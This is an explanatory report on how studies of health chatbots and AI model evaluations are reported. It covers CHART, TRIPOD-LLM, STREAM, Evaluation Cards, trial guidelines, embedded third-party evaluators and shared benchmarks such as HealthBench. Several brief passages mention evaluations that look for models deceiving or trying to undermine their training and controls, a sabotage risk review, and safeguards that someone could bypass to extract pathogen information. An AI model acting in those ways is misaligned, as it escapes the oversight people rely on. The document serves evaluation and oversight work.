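Suppose the clinic's original paper said only that ChatGPT was "80% accurate" on 30 patient questions. To complete CHART, the staff would have to add details like these:

| Subject | What the clinic writes |
|---|---|
| Model and chatbot | ChatGPT, closed-source; the menu showed "GPT-5.2" but no snapshot |
| Source of the prompts | A nurse and two receptionists wrote them from memory; no patients took part |
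| Access route | Public website, free account |
| Date and place | 3 March 2026, Leeds, UK |
| Chat sessions | All 30 questions in one conversation |
| Reference standard | The two doctors' own judgement |
| Graders | Two of the clinic's doctors, who knew the answers came from ChatGPT |
| Sample size | As many questions as the staff could think of in an hour |
| Reproducibility | Not assessed |
| Failed answers | Five were incomplete; one told a patient with chest pain to rest until morning |

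The paper would also have to include all 30 prompts and all 30 answers.

Some of these details affect how to interpret the 80%. One of the six failures was dangerous, and ChatGPT's earlier answers may have influenced its later ones because every question was asked in the same conversation.

The appendix may be more useful than any of the entries. The rival chatbot at the hospital in the next town passed 18 of 30 different questions. With the appendix, the hospital's pharmacists can regrade the clinic's answers against their national guideline. If ChatGPT drops from 24 passes to 19 when regraded, most of the apparent gap came from the hospital's stricter grading. The hospital can also put the clinic's 30 questions to its own chatbot. Reporting gives other teams the materials for a comparison, even though it doesn't make the two original percentages comparable.

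The staff can't report the model snapshot, the temperature or ChatGPT's hidden instructions, because the website doesn't show them. They know how often the two doctors agreed and whether web search was on, but no CHART subitem specifically mentions either. TRIPOD-LLM covers agreement between graders, and MI-CLEAR-LLM covers features around the model, such as hidden instructions and memory, if the team knows about them.

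### What a paper can omit and still comply with CHART

CHART's subitem on parameters applies only if the team used a new, tuned or fine-tuned model, and there is no separate subitem for the sampling settings of an unmodified model. The CHART Collaborative's companion paper, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), treats changing the temperature as a form of tuning, so a team that changes the temperature has to report it. A team that uses an API and keeps the default temperature can call its model unmodified and skip the subitem, although the default affects the answers just as much.

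The companion paper includes an invented study to show how authors might fill in each line of the checklist. This example describes its GPT-4o as unmodified but still reports a temperature of 0.8, so the Collaborative may want all studies to report temperature, though the checklist's wording doesn't ensure that they do.

More seriously, that invented study uses the ChatGPT website but reports an exact snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Park and colleagues warn that a chat page labelled "gpt-4o" may be running any of several snapshots without notice, and they list three. The website generally hides the temperature as well. Researchers who copied the example could report a snapshot and a temperature that they had no way to check. Leaving these details blank would be better, because a second team might otherwise repeat the study on the wrong model without realising it.

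The example is also inconsistent about harm. Two surgeons think that a wrong answer could have caused considerable harm by delaying surgery, but on the next line the authors report no potentially harmful answers. The Collaborative cautions that the examples illustrate the checklist and not good methods, but authors in a hurry will probably copy them.

CHART doesn't require repeated runs either. The relevant subitem covers "any evaluation of reproducibility", and the invented study complies by stating that it did no such evaluation. The checklist's flow diagram has a box for the number of repeat queries, their dates and any discrepancies, where a team could enter zero. MI-CLEAR-LLM is more specific about attempts, but a team that made only one can comply by reporting that.

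CHART does not cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time. Huo and colleagues plan extensions for these designs, and until then advise using CHART together with the guideline for the design, which for trials is CONSORT. A randomised study like Bean and colleagues' would therefore need two checklists. Few papers are affected so far, but some of them are among the most informative, because they test what people do with a chatbot's advice.

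CHART also has no subitem that specifically covers the version or instructions of a model used to grade answers. Its subitem on graders refers to "team members", and its flow diagram has a space for the number of automated evaluators. TRIPOD-LLM comes closer, with an item on the characteristics of any model that labelled the data.

These gaps are in the August 2025 text, and both guidelines are meant to change. Huo and colleagues planned to review developments every six months until 2026, and to alter an item only if at least 90% of a 14-member panel agreed. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines, lists no revision in its record of their checklist. This is weak evidence that there has been none, because the network last updated the record on 6 August 2025, within days of publication. Gallifant and colleagues planned a review every three months and asked authors to cite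 the version they used, since a claim to have followed TRIPOD-LLM could otherwise become as ambiguous as a claim to have tested ChatGPT.

### Radiology papers before and after TRIPOD-LLM

An early test of whether checklists change practice comes from radiology. Suh and colleagues checked 246 papers on language models, published between the release of ChatGPT and the end of 2024, for details listed in TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM. They split the papers at 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM first appeared as a preprint, *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement* (2024).

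| What the paper gives | Before (124 papers) | After (122 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 33 (26.6%) | 35 (28.7%) |
| Date of access | 46 (37.1%) | 42 (34.4%) |
| Full prompts | 64 (51.6%) | 37 (30.3%) |
| Some prompts, as examples | 32 (25.8%) | 49 (40.2%) |
| Number of attempts | 34 (27.4%) | 22 (18.0%) |

The share of papers reporting an exact version rose by about two percentage points. With so few papers, the 95% interval runs from roughly −9 to +13 points, so reporting could have improved noticeably or got worse. After Suh and colleagues corrected for their 27 comparisons, only the fall in reporting of full prompts was statistically significant.

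The "after" period lasted only five months, so it is a weak test of the guideline. Suh and colleagues sorted papers by publication date, as they acknowledge, and many of those published in autumn 2024 were probably submitted before the preprint appeared. The researchers may have queried the models months before that. If they hadn't recorded the model version at the time, they couldn't have reported it later, even with a checklist.

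The checklists were also very new. MI-CLEAR-LLM came out on 12 September 2024, and the journal version of TRIPOD-LLM came out in January 2025, after the last paper in the review. CHART was still in development. Editors had little opportunity to enforce any of them, and the comparison doesn't separate authors who used a checklist from those who had never seen one. A fairer test would compare journals that require a checklist with journals that don't, using papers submitted well after the checklist was published.

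The fall in full prompts is harder to explain. The preprint is an unlikely cause, since its items encourage authors to say more about their prompts. Many of the later papers printed examples instead of all their prompts, but the number with no prompts also rose, from 28 to 36. Confidentiality might explain the fall, since later studies used real hospital data slightly more often (55 papers against 47) and authors can't publish a prompt that contains a patient's records. But papers about radiology reports, where confidential text seems most likely, gave full prompts about as often as the other papers (40 of 93, against 61 of 153).

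### CONSORT's longer record

CONSORT, the checklist for randomised trials, has had far longer to change how studies are reported. It dates from 1996, with updates in 2001 and 2010, and many medical journals endorse it. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to check 21,041 trial reports from 1966 to 2024 against the list, one item at a time.

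Trials published between 1966 and 1990 reported an average of 27.3% of the items, compared with 33.9% for 1990–2000 and 57.0% for 2010–2024. The paper's relative increase for the latest period implies about 45% for 2000–2010. Reporting improved substantially, but trials published since the 2010 version still left out over two-fifths of the items on average.

CONSORT may not have caused all of the improvement. Srinivasan and colleagues note that much of it coincided with the checklist's publication and updates, but they had no comparison group of similar papers without a checklist. Trial registration and online appendices also spread during those decades, and either could have led authors to report more.

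The trend is more reliable than the percentages. Tsybulnik and colleagues' three models gave widely different ratings of CONSORT compliance, so a different grader could have put the latest figure well above or below 57%. Srinivasan and colleagues used the same model for every period, which makes comparisons over time fairer, although the model may have been less accurate on poor scans of older papers.

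Srinivasan and colleagues also had four reviewers check 2,210 of the model's judgements. The reviewers rated 81% correct, 10% partly correct and 8% incorrect. Many of the errors involved events that may never happen in a trial, such as a change to the planned outcomes. The model tended to record these as unreported when there was nothing to report. Srinivasan and colleagues dropped four such items from the analysis. They checked only each trial's main article, so a detail found only in a separate protocol paper counted as missing.

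The improvement didn't extend equally to the details readers most need. Almost all the papers (95.9%) explained the scientific background, but only 3,392 (16.1%) described allocation concealment, which is how researchers keep staff from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Without concealment, a doctor can steer sicker patients into one group. The 16.1% includes papers from before CONSORT existed, but even if all 3,392 had come from 2010–2024, they would make up less than a third of that period's 10,447 papers.

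Huo and colleagues expect the main barrier to CHART to be reaching the right audience, and they published it in six journals at once. CONSORT's record suggests reaching that audience won't be enough. After almost 30 years, few people who run trials can be unaware of CONSORT, but many still omit important items. Srinivasan and colleagues call for stricter enforcement during peer review, and Gallifant and colleagues want journals to enforce TRIPOD-LLM when authors submit their papers.

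To enforce a reporting checklist, an editor has to check the completed form against the paper. Authors normally fill in the form by giving the page where each detail appears, so the form alone doesn't show whether the details are there or whether an "N/A" is justified. One completed copy of the form from *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement* contains only page numbers and "N/A". In a completed CHART form, *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, the item on providing a study protocol is marked "N/A", although any study can have one.

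### A well-reported study with one run per question

A paper can follow a checklist closely and still leave a central question about its results unanswered. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, a study of diabetic nerve pain, is a good example because its reporting is unusually thorough. The team completed the CHART checklist and included every prompt and answer in a supplement. They recorded the model name each website displayed and didn't guess at technical details the provider hadn't disclosed, which is much safer than what the invented study in the CHART companion paper does.

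The grading was careful too. For each of the 60 questions, the team listed six elements that a good answer should contain, and they fixed the list the day before scoring began. The five graders practised on 25 answers to other questions, then scored the real answers in random order without seeing the chatbots' names. They agreed closely on which answers were unsafe (kappa 0.87). Of the 28 unsafe answers, the team rated 10 as minor, 12 as moderate and 6 as major in severity. One major case was advice to soak a numb foot in warm water, which can burn a patient who can't feel the heat.

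Yet the team ran each question only once per chatbot and stated in the paper that it didn't assess how reproducible the answers were. CHART requires only that statement about reproducibility.

Even perfect reporting of a single run can't show whether a chatbot answers the same questions unsafely every time. Doubao gave 9 unsafe answers out of 60. It might always answer those nine questions unsafely, in which case its developer could find and fix them. Or it might have a 20% chance of answering each of 45 questions unsafely, which would also produce nine unsafe answers on average. In that case, a patient who asked the same question twice could get safe advice the first time and dangerous advice the second, and fixing the nine answers in the paper would barely help.

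Grading is probably the main obstacle to repeating everything. Five people each assessed 300 answers, and a full second run would have doubled those 1,500 assessments. Asking only 12 of the 60 questions again on all five chatbots would have added 60 answers, a fifth more work, and given a rough idea of how often the verdicts changed. The team could have chosen the 12 from those where a bad answer would do the most damage.

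### Why a full checklist doesn't make a study sound

CHART's subitem on blinding requires authors to state whether the graders knew which chatbot they were assessing. A study whose graders knew can meet this requirement by saying so. Most of the other items also require only that the paper report a piece of information, not that the team made a good choice.

Suppose a company picks 20 questions it knows its chatbot answers well, has its own sales staff grade the answers, and reports all of this. Another team draws 300 questions at random from patients' messages, runs each three times, and has blinded specialists grade the answers, but doesn't report the city where it ran the queries. The company could satisfy all 39 of CHART's subitems, while the second team would miss one. A reader who judged quality by the number of completed subitems would rate the company's study above the better-designed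 one.

An appraiser of a study's quality uses the same information to judge how likely the design was to produce a wrong result, and in which direction. For the company's study, the appraiser would conclude that the choice of questions and graders probably inflated the score. This judgement depends on good reporting, because the appraiser couldn't make it without knowing who did the grading.

Gallifant and colleagues state that TRIPOD-LLM is not a quality appraisal tool and doesn't prescribe how to evaluate a model. Huo and colleagues likewise describe CHART as "a reporting guideline rather than a critical appraisal tool", and add that no appraisal tool for studies of chatbot health advice existed when they published it.

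The University of New South Wales, where CHART co-author Anthony Sunjaya works, blurred the distinction between guidance on reporting studies and guidance on designing or appraising them. It announced the checklist under the title *A new guide to designing reporting and appraising studies of AI Chatbots* (2025), although the announcement itself calls it a reporting tool.

Medical AI in general also has fewer tools for appraisal than for reporting. In *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies*, Cabello, Ruiz Garcia and colleagues (2025) searched the literature up to April 2024 and found 46 tools: 26 reporting guides, 16 for critical appraisal, two for study quality and two for risk of bias. The team thought there was probably no quality tool specifically for chatbot studies yet, so they looked at how existing reviews of chatbots had judged bias. They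 said the design, reporting and appraisal of chatbot studies urgently needed to improve.

Huo and colleagues hope that attention to CHART's items will improve methods indirectly. That could happen, since researchers who know they will have to report unblinded grading may decide to blind it, but it depends on when they read the list. Huo and colleagues suggest using CHART early in the writing of a paper, and by then the team has usually finished its queries and grading. Like Gallifant and colleagues, they also want funders to encourage or require a plan based on the checklist in grant applications, which would come early enough to affect the design. Reading the item on chat sessions before they begin would let the clinic's staff open a new conversation for each question, rather than only report afterwards that they hadn't.

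## Reporting standards for third-party evaluations outside medicine

Evaluations of AI outside medicine have similar reporting gaps, including those that companies run on their own models. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties (people other than the developer). The team looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored each subject from 0 to 3:

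- 0: no evaluation
- 1: a vague mention, such as "we check for bias"
- 2: a result, with little about how the developer got it
- 3: enough detail for readers to understand the result in context

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a developer's report scored 0 for every subject it ignored, whereas the team found third-party papers by searching for those subjects. A paper that covered only bias could average at most 0.43 across all seven subjects, so the 2.64 must leave out subjects that a paper didn't address. The gap is good evidence that developers often report nothing, but weaker evidence that they report badly when they address a subject. The scores also measure the detail of the reporting rather than the quality of the evaluation.

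Some developers have become less forthcoming. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Scores for environmental reporting averaged 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025, although different companies released models in the two periods. The team interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One said that developers often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation, and another said that the environment had become a sensitive subject.

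Third parties can fill some of these gaps by running their own tests, but not the gap on working conditions, because only the developer knows whom it hired and what it paid them. Only 15 of the 186 developers' reports mentioned working conditions.

### STREAM and tests for dangerous abilities

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a voluntary standard for model reports, the documents that developers publish alongside new models. The standard covers benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The developer is responsible for the report, but an outside evaluator that built a test can fill in the parts it knows best.

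STREAM has 28 criteria:

| Subject | Criteria |
|---|---|
| The threat each test is relevant to | 3 |
| How the team built and graded the test | 9 |
| The model version and how the team prompted it | 3 |
| The model's results | 3 |
| Comparison with human performance | 5 |
| What the developer concludes | 5 |

Some criteria are alternatives to each other. For example, the three on grading by a model don't apply to a test graded only by people. A report earns 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 for each it partly satisfies and 0 for each it doesn't satisfy. Only information in the model report counts, so a developer can't earn points by referring readers to the paper that introduced the benchmark.

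Developers sometimes change a benchmark and keep its name. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI used ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. An o3 score on the new version isn't comparable with another model's score on the original. STREAM requires developers to acknowledge and justify such changes.

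The standard covers several things that CHART and TRIPOD-LLM leave out or treat more lightly. If a model graded the answers, the developer has to identify it, describe its instructions, and say whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or another model. For every test, the developer has to report the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. It also has to say what score would suggest that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it chose that threshold before seeing the results. The clinic that found ChatGPT "80% accurate" never set a score below which it would warn patients against using it, so its doctors could call almost any result reassuring.

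McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and tried the scoring system on several existing model reports. Five people also used a near-final draft to score two recent reports, and the team reworded criteria in response to their comments. These steps tested whether the criteria are usable, but not whether reports that score well are easier to compare.

STREAM has a loophole like the one in CHART. A developer that never checked its grading model against human graders can still earn the full point on that criterion by briefly explaining why it didn't.

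### Evaluation Cards and 100,000 results

People have to write and read each STREAM report. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces software that gathers results from existing databases and puts them in a common format. Evaluators can add information but don't have to fill in a form. At the time of the paper, the software covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

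The tool gives each result a path that shows exactly what the score refers to. "GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH" could mean several things, because MATH is a family of tests. The path traces this score to a version with 500 problems, then to its advanced mathematics section, and then to accuracy as the measure. The tool also matches different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", but it can't determine which snapshot of the model was tested if the source didn't record it.

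The tool shows readers four signals:

- Reproducibility: whether the record includes the temperature and the maximum length of an answer, plus further details for tests in which a model carries out a task in several steps.
- Completeness: how many of 28 fields about the benchmark contain information.
- Provenance: whether the developer or somebody else reported the score.
- Comparability: whether scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5%, and which recorded settings differ.

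A tool that collects other people's results can reasonably omit grades and pass marks, as this one does, but readers still have to decide how much each gap matters.

Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one of the details needed for the reproducibility signal. When a developer and a third party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the third parties' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

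The completeness figure needs more caution. The median benchmark had only three of its 28 fields filled (10.7%), but the tool takes much of its information from automatically generated cards, and it had matching cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark may score badly because nobody had generated a card for it, even if its original paper is thorough.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 groups (52%) that contained different organizations' results for the same measure, those results differed by more than the 5% threshold.

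Some of those differences are due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for. Suppose two teams run the same unchanged model once on the same 100 questions, and 12% of its verdicts change between runs. Their scores would differ by more than five points about 11% of the time. With 1,000 questions, that would almost never happen. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the differences in half the groups unless many of the benchmarks are very small. Different settings probably explain much of the rest, but most records don't include them, so the tool often can't explain the disagreements it detects.

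The tool adds to CHART and TRIPOD-LLM the ability to search and compare thousands of results automatically. A reviewer could find every study that used a given model snapshot and temperature, if the teams had recorded both. The tool is live and its code is open. Reuel, Chim and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, whose comments were mostly positive, but have not yet tested systematically whether the tool helps people make better judgements.

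The format only partly fits health studies. The clinic would get a reproducibility warning because it can't see ChatGPT's temperature setting. A team that used the API could avoid the warning by entering two settings, even if it left out its prompts.

### How to state what a trial found

Randomised trials such as Bean and colleagues' fall outside CHART and need standards of their own. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines for planning, running and reporting them. The guidelines rest on five principles: measure the right thing, check that the AI caused the effect, say who and what the result applies to, use sound statistics, and let others check the work.

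Anyone reviewing a trial can use a template to test its main claim. The claim has to name the people and their task, the AI access they received, the size of the effect and its uncertainty, the outcome, the comparison group, the period, and the limits of the conclusion. Suppose the clinic randomly gives half of 400 adults access to a chatbot and lets the others use whatever sources they like. Everyone reads a description of symptoms and decides how urgently the patient needs care. In the chatbot group, 120 of 200 people choose correctly, compared with 100 of 200 in the other group. The clinic could write:

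> In a single session, adults at one clinic read a description of symptoms and chose a level of care. Being assigned to a March 2026 snapshot of GPT-5.2, rather than to their usual sources, raised the share who chose the right level by an estimated 10 percentage points (95% interval 0 to 20). Applying this result to other patients, tasks or models would need more evidence.

The original claim that ChatGPT was "80% accurate" can't be stated in this form, because the clinic had no comparison group and did not measure anything patients did.

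Under the guidelines, the clinic would also have to describe its new result cautiously. The p-value is about 0.04, which meets the usual threshold of 0.05 but not the guidelines' threshold of 0.005 for new claims about cause and effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain at the stricter threshold, the clinic would need about 650 people in each group instead of 385. The larger sample would be a heavy burden for a small team, but the stricter threshold would reduce the number of false positives in the literature.

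Some guidelines cover problems that are missing from older trial checklists. A provider may update the model halfway through a trial, so researchers should use one fixed version throughout. People in the control group may also use a chatbot on their own. The clinic's trial would allow this because they can use their usual sources, but if most of them used ChatGPT, the trial would mainly compare one chatbot with another. The clinic's claim would mean little unless it recorded what they used.

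There is no numerical score. Instead, the framework distinguishes four levels of openness:

1. Disclosure: the researchers say what they did.
2. Sharing: they publish the materials, such as data and code.
3. Verification: someone independent confirms that the materials are complete and the code works.
4. Repeatability: others rerun the analysis, try different reasonable analyses, or repeat the trial with new participants.

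A completed CHART form mostly reaches the first level, but publishing all the prompts and answers reaches the second level for those materials. The paper acknowledges that nobody has piloted the new framework or tested whether following it improves research.

Two other documents show how loosely people use the idea of a reporting standard. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, has been piloting a new version of a questionnaire on how organizations manage AI risks. In one response in *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organization says it measures how often its systems' outputs are flagged and how performance differs between groups, and that it describes some of its metrics in system cards and research papers. Readers learn what kinds of things it measures but get no results to compare. In May 2026, OpenAI published a guide to third-party evaluations that emphasizes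 safeguards, validity and the software used to run tests, according to Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Outlines Playbook for Third-Party AI Model Evaluations*. A company's advice to its own evaluators can be useful, but other companies have no obligation to follow it.

### What only the provider knows

Even an outside team that follows all these standards can't report what the provider hides. The clinic would face these limits:

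| Detail | What the clinic can report | What only the provider can add |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | That it couldn't see them | The text, and when it changed |
| Safeguards | Which questions ChatGPT refused | Which filters were active, and whether one caused the refusal |
| Version | The name on the screen | The exact model that produced each answer |
| Tested and released systems | When and how it gained access | Whether other users got the same system |

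STREAM's criterion on versions addresses the last three rows. The developer has to say whether the version it tested was identical to the released one and whether all its safeguards were on. To earn the full point, a developer that tested only a different version has to estimate how much the two differ in ability.

This information can reverse the meaning of a score. If a model fails a test about making a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge, the testers may have prompted it badly, or a safeguard may have blocked an answer it could have given. In the last case, someone who bypassed the safeguard might get the answer. McCaslin and colleagues note that models with safeguards have sometimes scored higher than versions without them, so readers can't assume that safeguards always lower scores.

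A health study usually needs to test a chatbot with the same safeguards patients have. The clinic's 24 passes might depend on a filter that OpenAI later removes, and neither the model's name nor the clinic's CHART form would show the change.

### Access in return for control over publication

Some providers now let selected outsiders see this kind of information but keep some control over what those outsiders publish. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some of the information could help malicious people, and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive.

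Six METR employees have company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasizes that Anthropic can't veto their reports. However, Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important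 evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The amount of redaction varies between reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of this work as an essential part of the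 agreement. Transluce's six-week pilot, described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, reviews the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable.

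Redactions make later comparisons harder even if every published conclusion is correct. Suppose METR tests two companies in the same way and concludes that both pose a low risk. One lets it publish the scores and settings, and the other allows only the conclusion. Readers can't tell whether the second company's risk was far below the danger level or just under it. If METR returns a year later and finds a higher risk, readers can't tell how much it has risen, and without the settings another evaluator can't repeat the first test to find out. If the report notes that the scores are missing, readers at least won't assume that the two reports rest on equally open evidence.

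Publishing the full details late is less damaging than never publishing them, but it leaves others less time to test the same system. If a provider retires a model six months after an evaluation and the report takes four months to come out, other teams have only two months to check the results.

Embedded evaluators may also study different systems from the ones the public uses. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version comes too late, because some serious risks arise when a company uses a model internally before release. That is a good reason to test earlier versions, but outside researchers can't compare the results with tests of the released chatbot unless the report explains how the two versions differ. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who worked on both the social impact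 study and Evaluation Cards, has said that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

None of the agreements described here is about health advice, but a clinic would need much less than employee-like access. OpenAI could confirm that its website used the same model and hidden instructions from 3 to 5 March without revealing the instructions. This wouldn't let anyone recreate the system, but it would rule out an unannounced change to either as the reason answers differed between days.

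### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

More reporting takes time, and developers often write model reports to tight commercial deadlines. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM so that developers mainly describe work they have already done. They provide a three-page template, and their own example answers needed only a few sentences for many criteria. This is a reasonable reply for large companies, but Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues warn that new requirements could burden small developers more. They suggest shared public tools for reporting things such as energy use. Evaluation Cards avoids most of the work by collecting information automatically, but it can't collect settings that nobody recorded.

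The framework for randomised trials does the least to address the resources an evaluation requires. It offers no lighter version because strength in one area can't make up for a flaw in another. It proposes developing templates, training and sample-size calculators, but these don't help a team that can't recruit 1,300 people.

Security is a more serious objection to publishing tests about weapons, because a detailed example question could teach readers something dangerous. STREAM lets developers redact sensitive parts, or give the missing details to an independent body that confirms in the model report that it has seen them. METR did something similar for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it an unredacted version. METR discussed the redactions and judged that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, but suggested further analysis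 in places.

The same arrangement can protect commercial secrets, but then readers have to trust the independent body. It can confirm that a number exists and supports the conclusion, but reviewers still can't pool the number and other teams can't reuse the prompt. Companies could reduce this loss by withholding only the details that would help a competitor and publishing those that identify the test. The dates, number of runs and grading rules will rarely reveal how a company trained its model.

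Developers may also fear that honest reporting will damage their reputation or expose them to lawsuits. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues propose legal protection for companies that report problems in good faith. They recognize that publicizing gaps could encourage companies to fill them with superficial statements.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to make such box-ticking harder by asking specific questions. A company can answer "How did you develop the test?" with a vague paragraph, but it is harder to be vague about whether someone independent reviewed the answer key. As with CHART, though, a company could still get credit for reporting that there was no independent review.

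## Shared questions, archived answers and reference models

Even if the clinic learned from OpenAI exactly which system it had tested, the clinic and the hospital would still have used different questions and graders. To link their results, the teams need something in common. They can have the same graders mark both sets of saved answers, put the same questions to both chatbots, or test the same unchanging model alongside each chatbot as a reference.

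### Regrading saved answers

Saved answers remain available after the model that wrote them is retired, so a third team could shuffle the clinic's and the hospital's 60 answers together and grade them by one standard. This would remove the difference in graders but not the difference in questions.

*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides an archive that allows this. It contains one reply from each of 20 models to 610 mental health conversations selected from HealthBench. Three of those models graded every reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave marks 0.077 above the overall mean of 0.524 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave marks 0.045 below it, but the three graders ranked the 20 models almost identically. The archive includes replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a future team could grade them alongside a new model's replies even if OpenAI no longer offers the older model.

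Regrading also shows how much a score depends on the rubric. Suppose a rubric gives 6 points for mentioning at least one of three warning signs of a dangerous sore throat. An answer that mentions only trouble breathing gets all 6 points, but it would get 2 if each sign were worth 2 points. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split criteria like this in HealthBench Professional and regraded the same answers. Scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points, depending mainly on the grader. Splitting criteria that required every item in a list raised scores, because answers could now earn partial credit. With both kinds split, the overall scores of six models fell by between 0.6 and 2.9 points, and their ranking didn't change. Neither way of scoring is automatically right, since the doctor who wrote the criterion may have thought one warning sign was enough.

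An archive is more useful if it includes the rest of the conversation. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 15,555 real health conversations from four countries. Graders rated about one conversation in five as high-risk when they saw each of ChatGPT's answers in isolation, and that share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points when they also considered what the user had revealed earlier. A team with only the final questions and answers couldn't have discovered this increase. However, clinics often can't publish real patients' messages, so public archives will probably rely mostly on invented questions.

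An archive can't show how a retired chatbot would have answered a new question. It can show how much the chatbot's answers to an old question varied, but only if the team saved several runs.

### HealthBench and MedHELM as shared tests

HealthBench is the closest thing health research has to a common set of questions. According to Flathers and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all use it in their own reporting. Outside researchers have adapted it for Japan and used it to study disagreement between doctors. Flathers and colleagues repeated OpenAI's test of GPT-4.1 on the 1,000 conversations in HealthBench's hard subset and got 0.157, compared with OpenAI's published score of 0.16. The scores could match this closely because both teams used the same questions, rubrics, grading model and grading instructions.

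*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) assembled 35 benchmarks covering more kinds of medical work, from replying to patients' messages to assigning billing codes. It tested nine models at a temperature of zero and recorded dated snapshots for several of them. Three models jointly graded the free-text answers. Testing all nine models cost at most about $11,700, an average of $1,300 each.

Outside groups seem to have reused MedHELM much less than HealthBench. MedHELM's code and leaderboard are public, but only 14 of its 35 benchmarks are. Another seven require permission and 14 are private, so an outside team can't repeat the full ranking.

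Bedi and colleagues kept those 14 private partly to protect patients and partly to keep the questions out of training data. A model trained on a test can score well from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some public base models (models not yet trained to act as chatbots) can write out test questions that weren't in the prompt, including the options and answers. HealthBench could also leak into training data because anyone can download its questions and rubrics, though this finding doesn't show that it has.

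The medical safety benchmark NOHARM offers a compromise, with 30% of its cases published and 70% held back. To see what leakage would look like, its team built two systems that exploited the published cases. Both did almost perfectly on those cases and clearly worse on the private ones. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports that none of the ordinary models tested showed that gap. Other teams can reuse the public cases, while the private ones serve as a check.

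Shared tests also become less able to distinguish between models over time. According to Epoch AI's *interpreting eci*, a benchmark usually takes one to three years to saturate, meaning that good models all score near the top. Models already score about 99% on MedQA, a set of licensing exam questions. HealthBench still leaves room for higher scores, but the best five models scored between 0.610 and 0.627 on its mental health subset, too close for Flathers and colleagues to separate them.

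For patients, the most serious limitation may be that teams usually run these tests through an API. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on their websites with the closest matching APIs, using identical prompts. The study covered seven systems and nine benchmarks and ran each question five times. The APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Changing the API's instructions and settings didn't reliably remove the gap. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, bias and flattery, not health advice, and the websites may not have run exactly the same models as the APIs.

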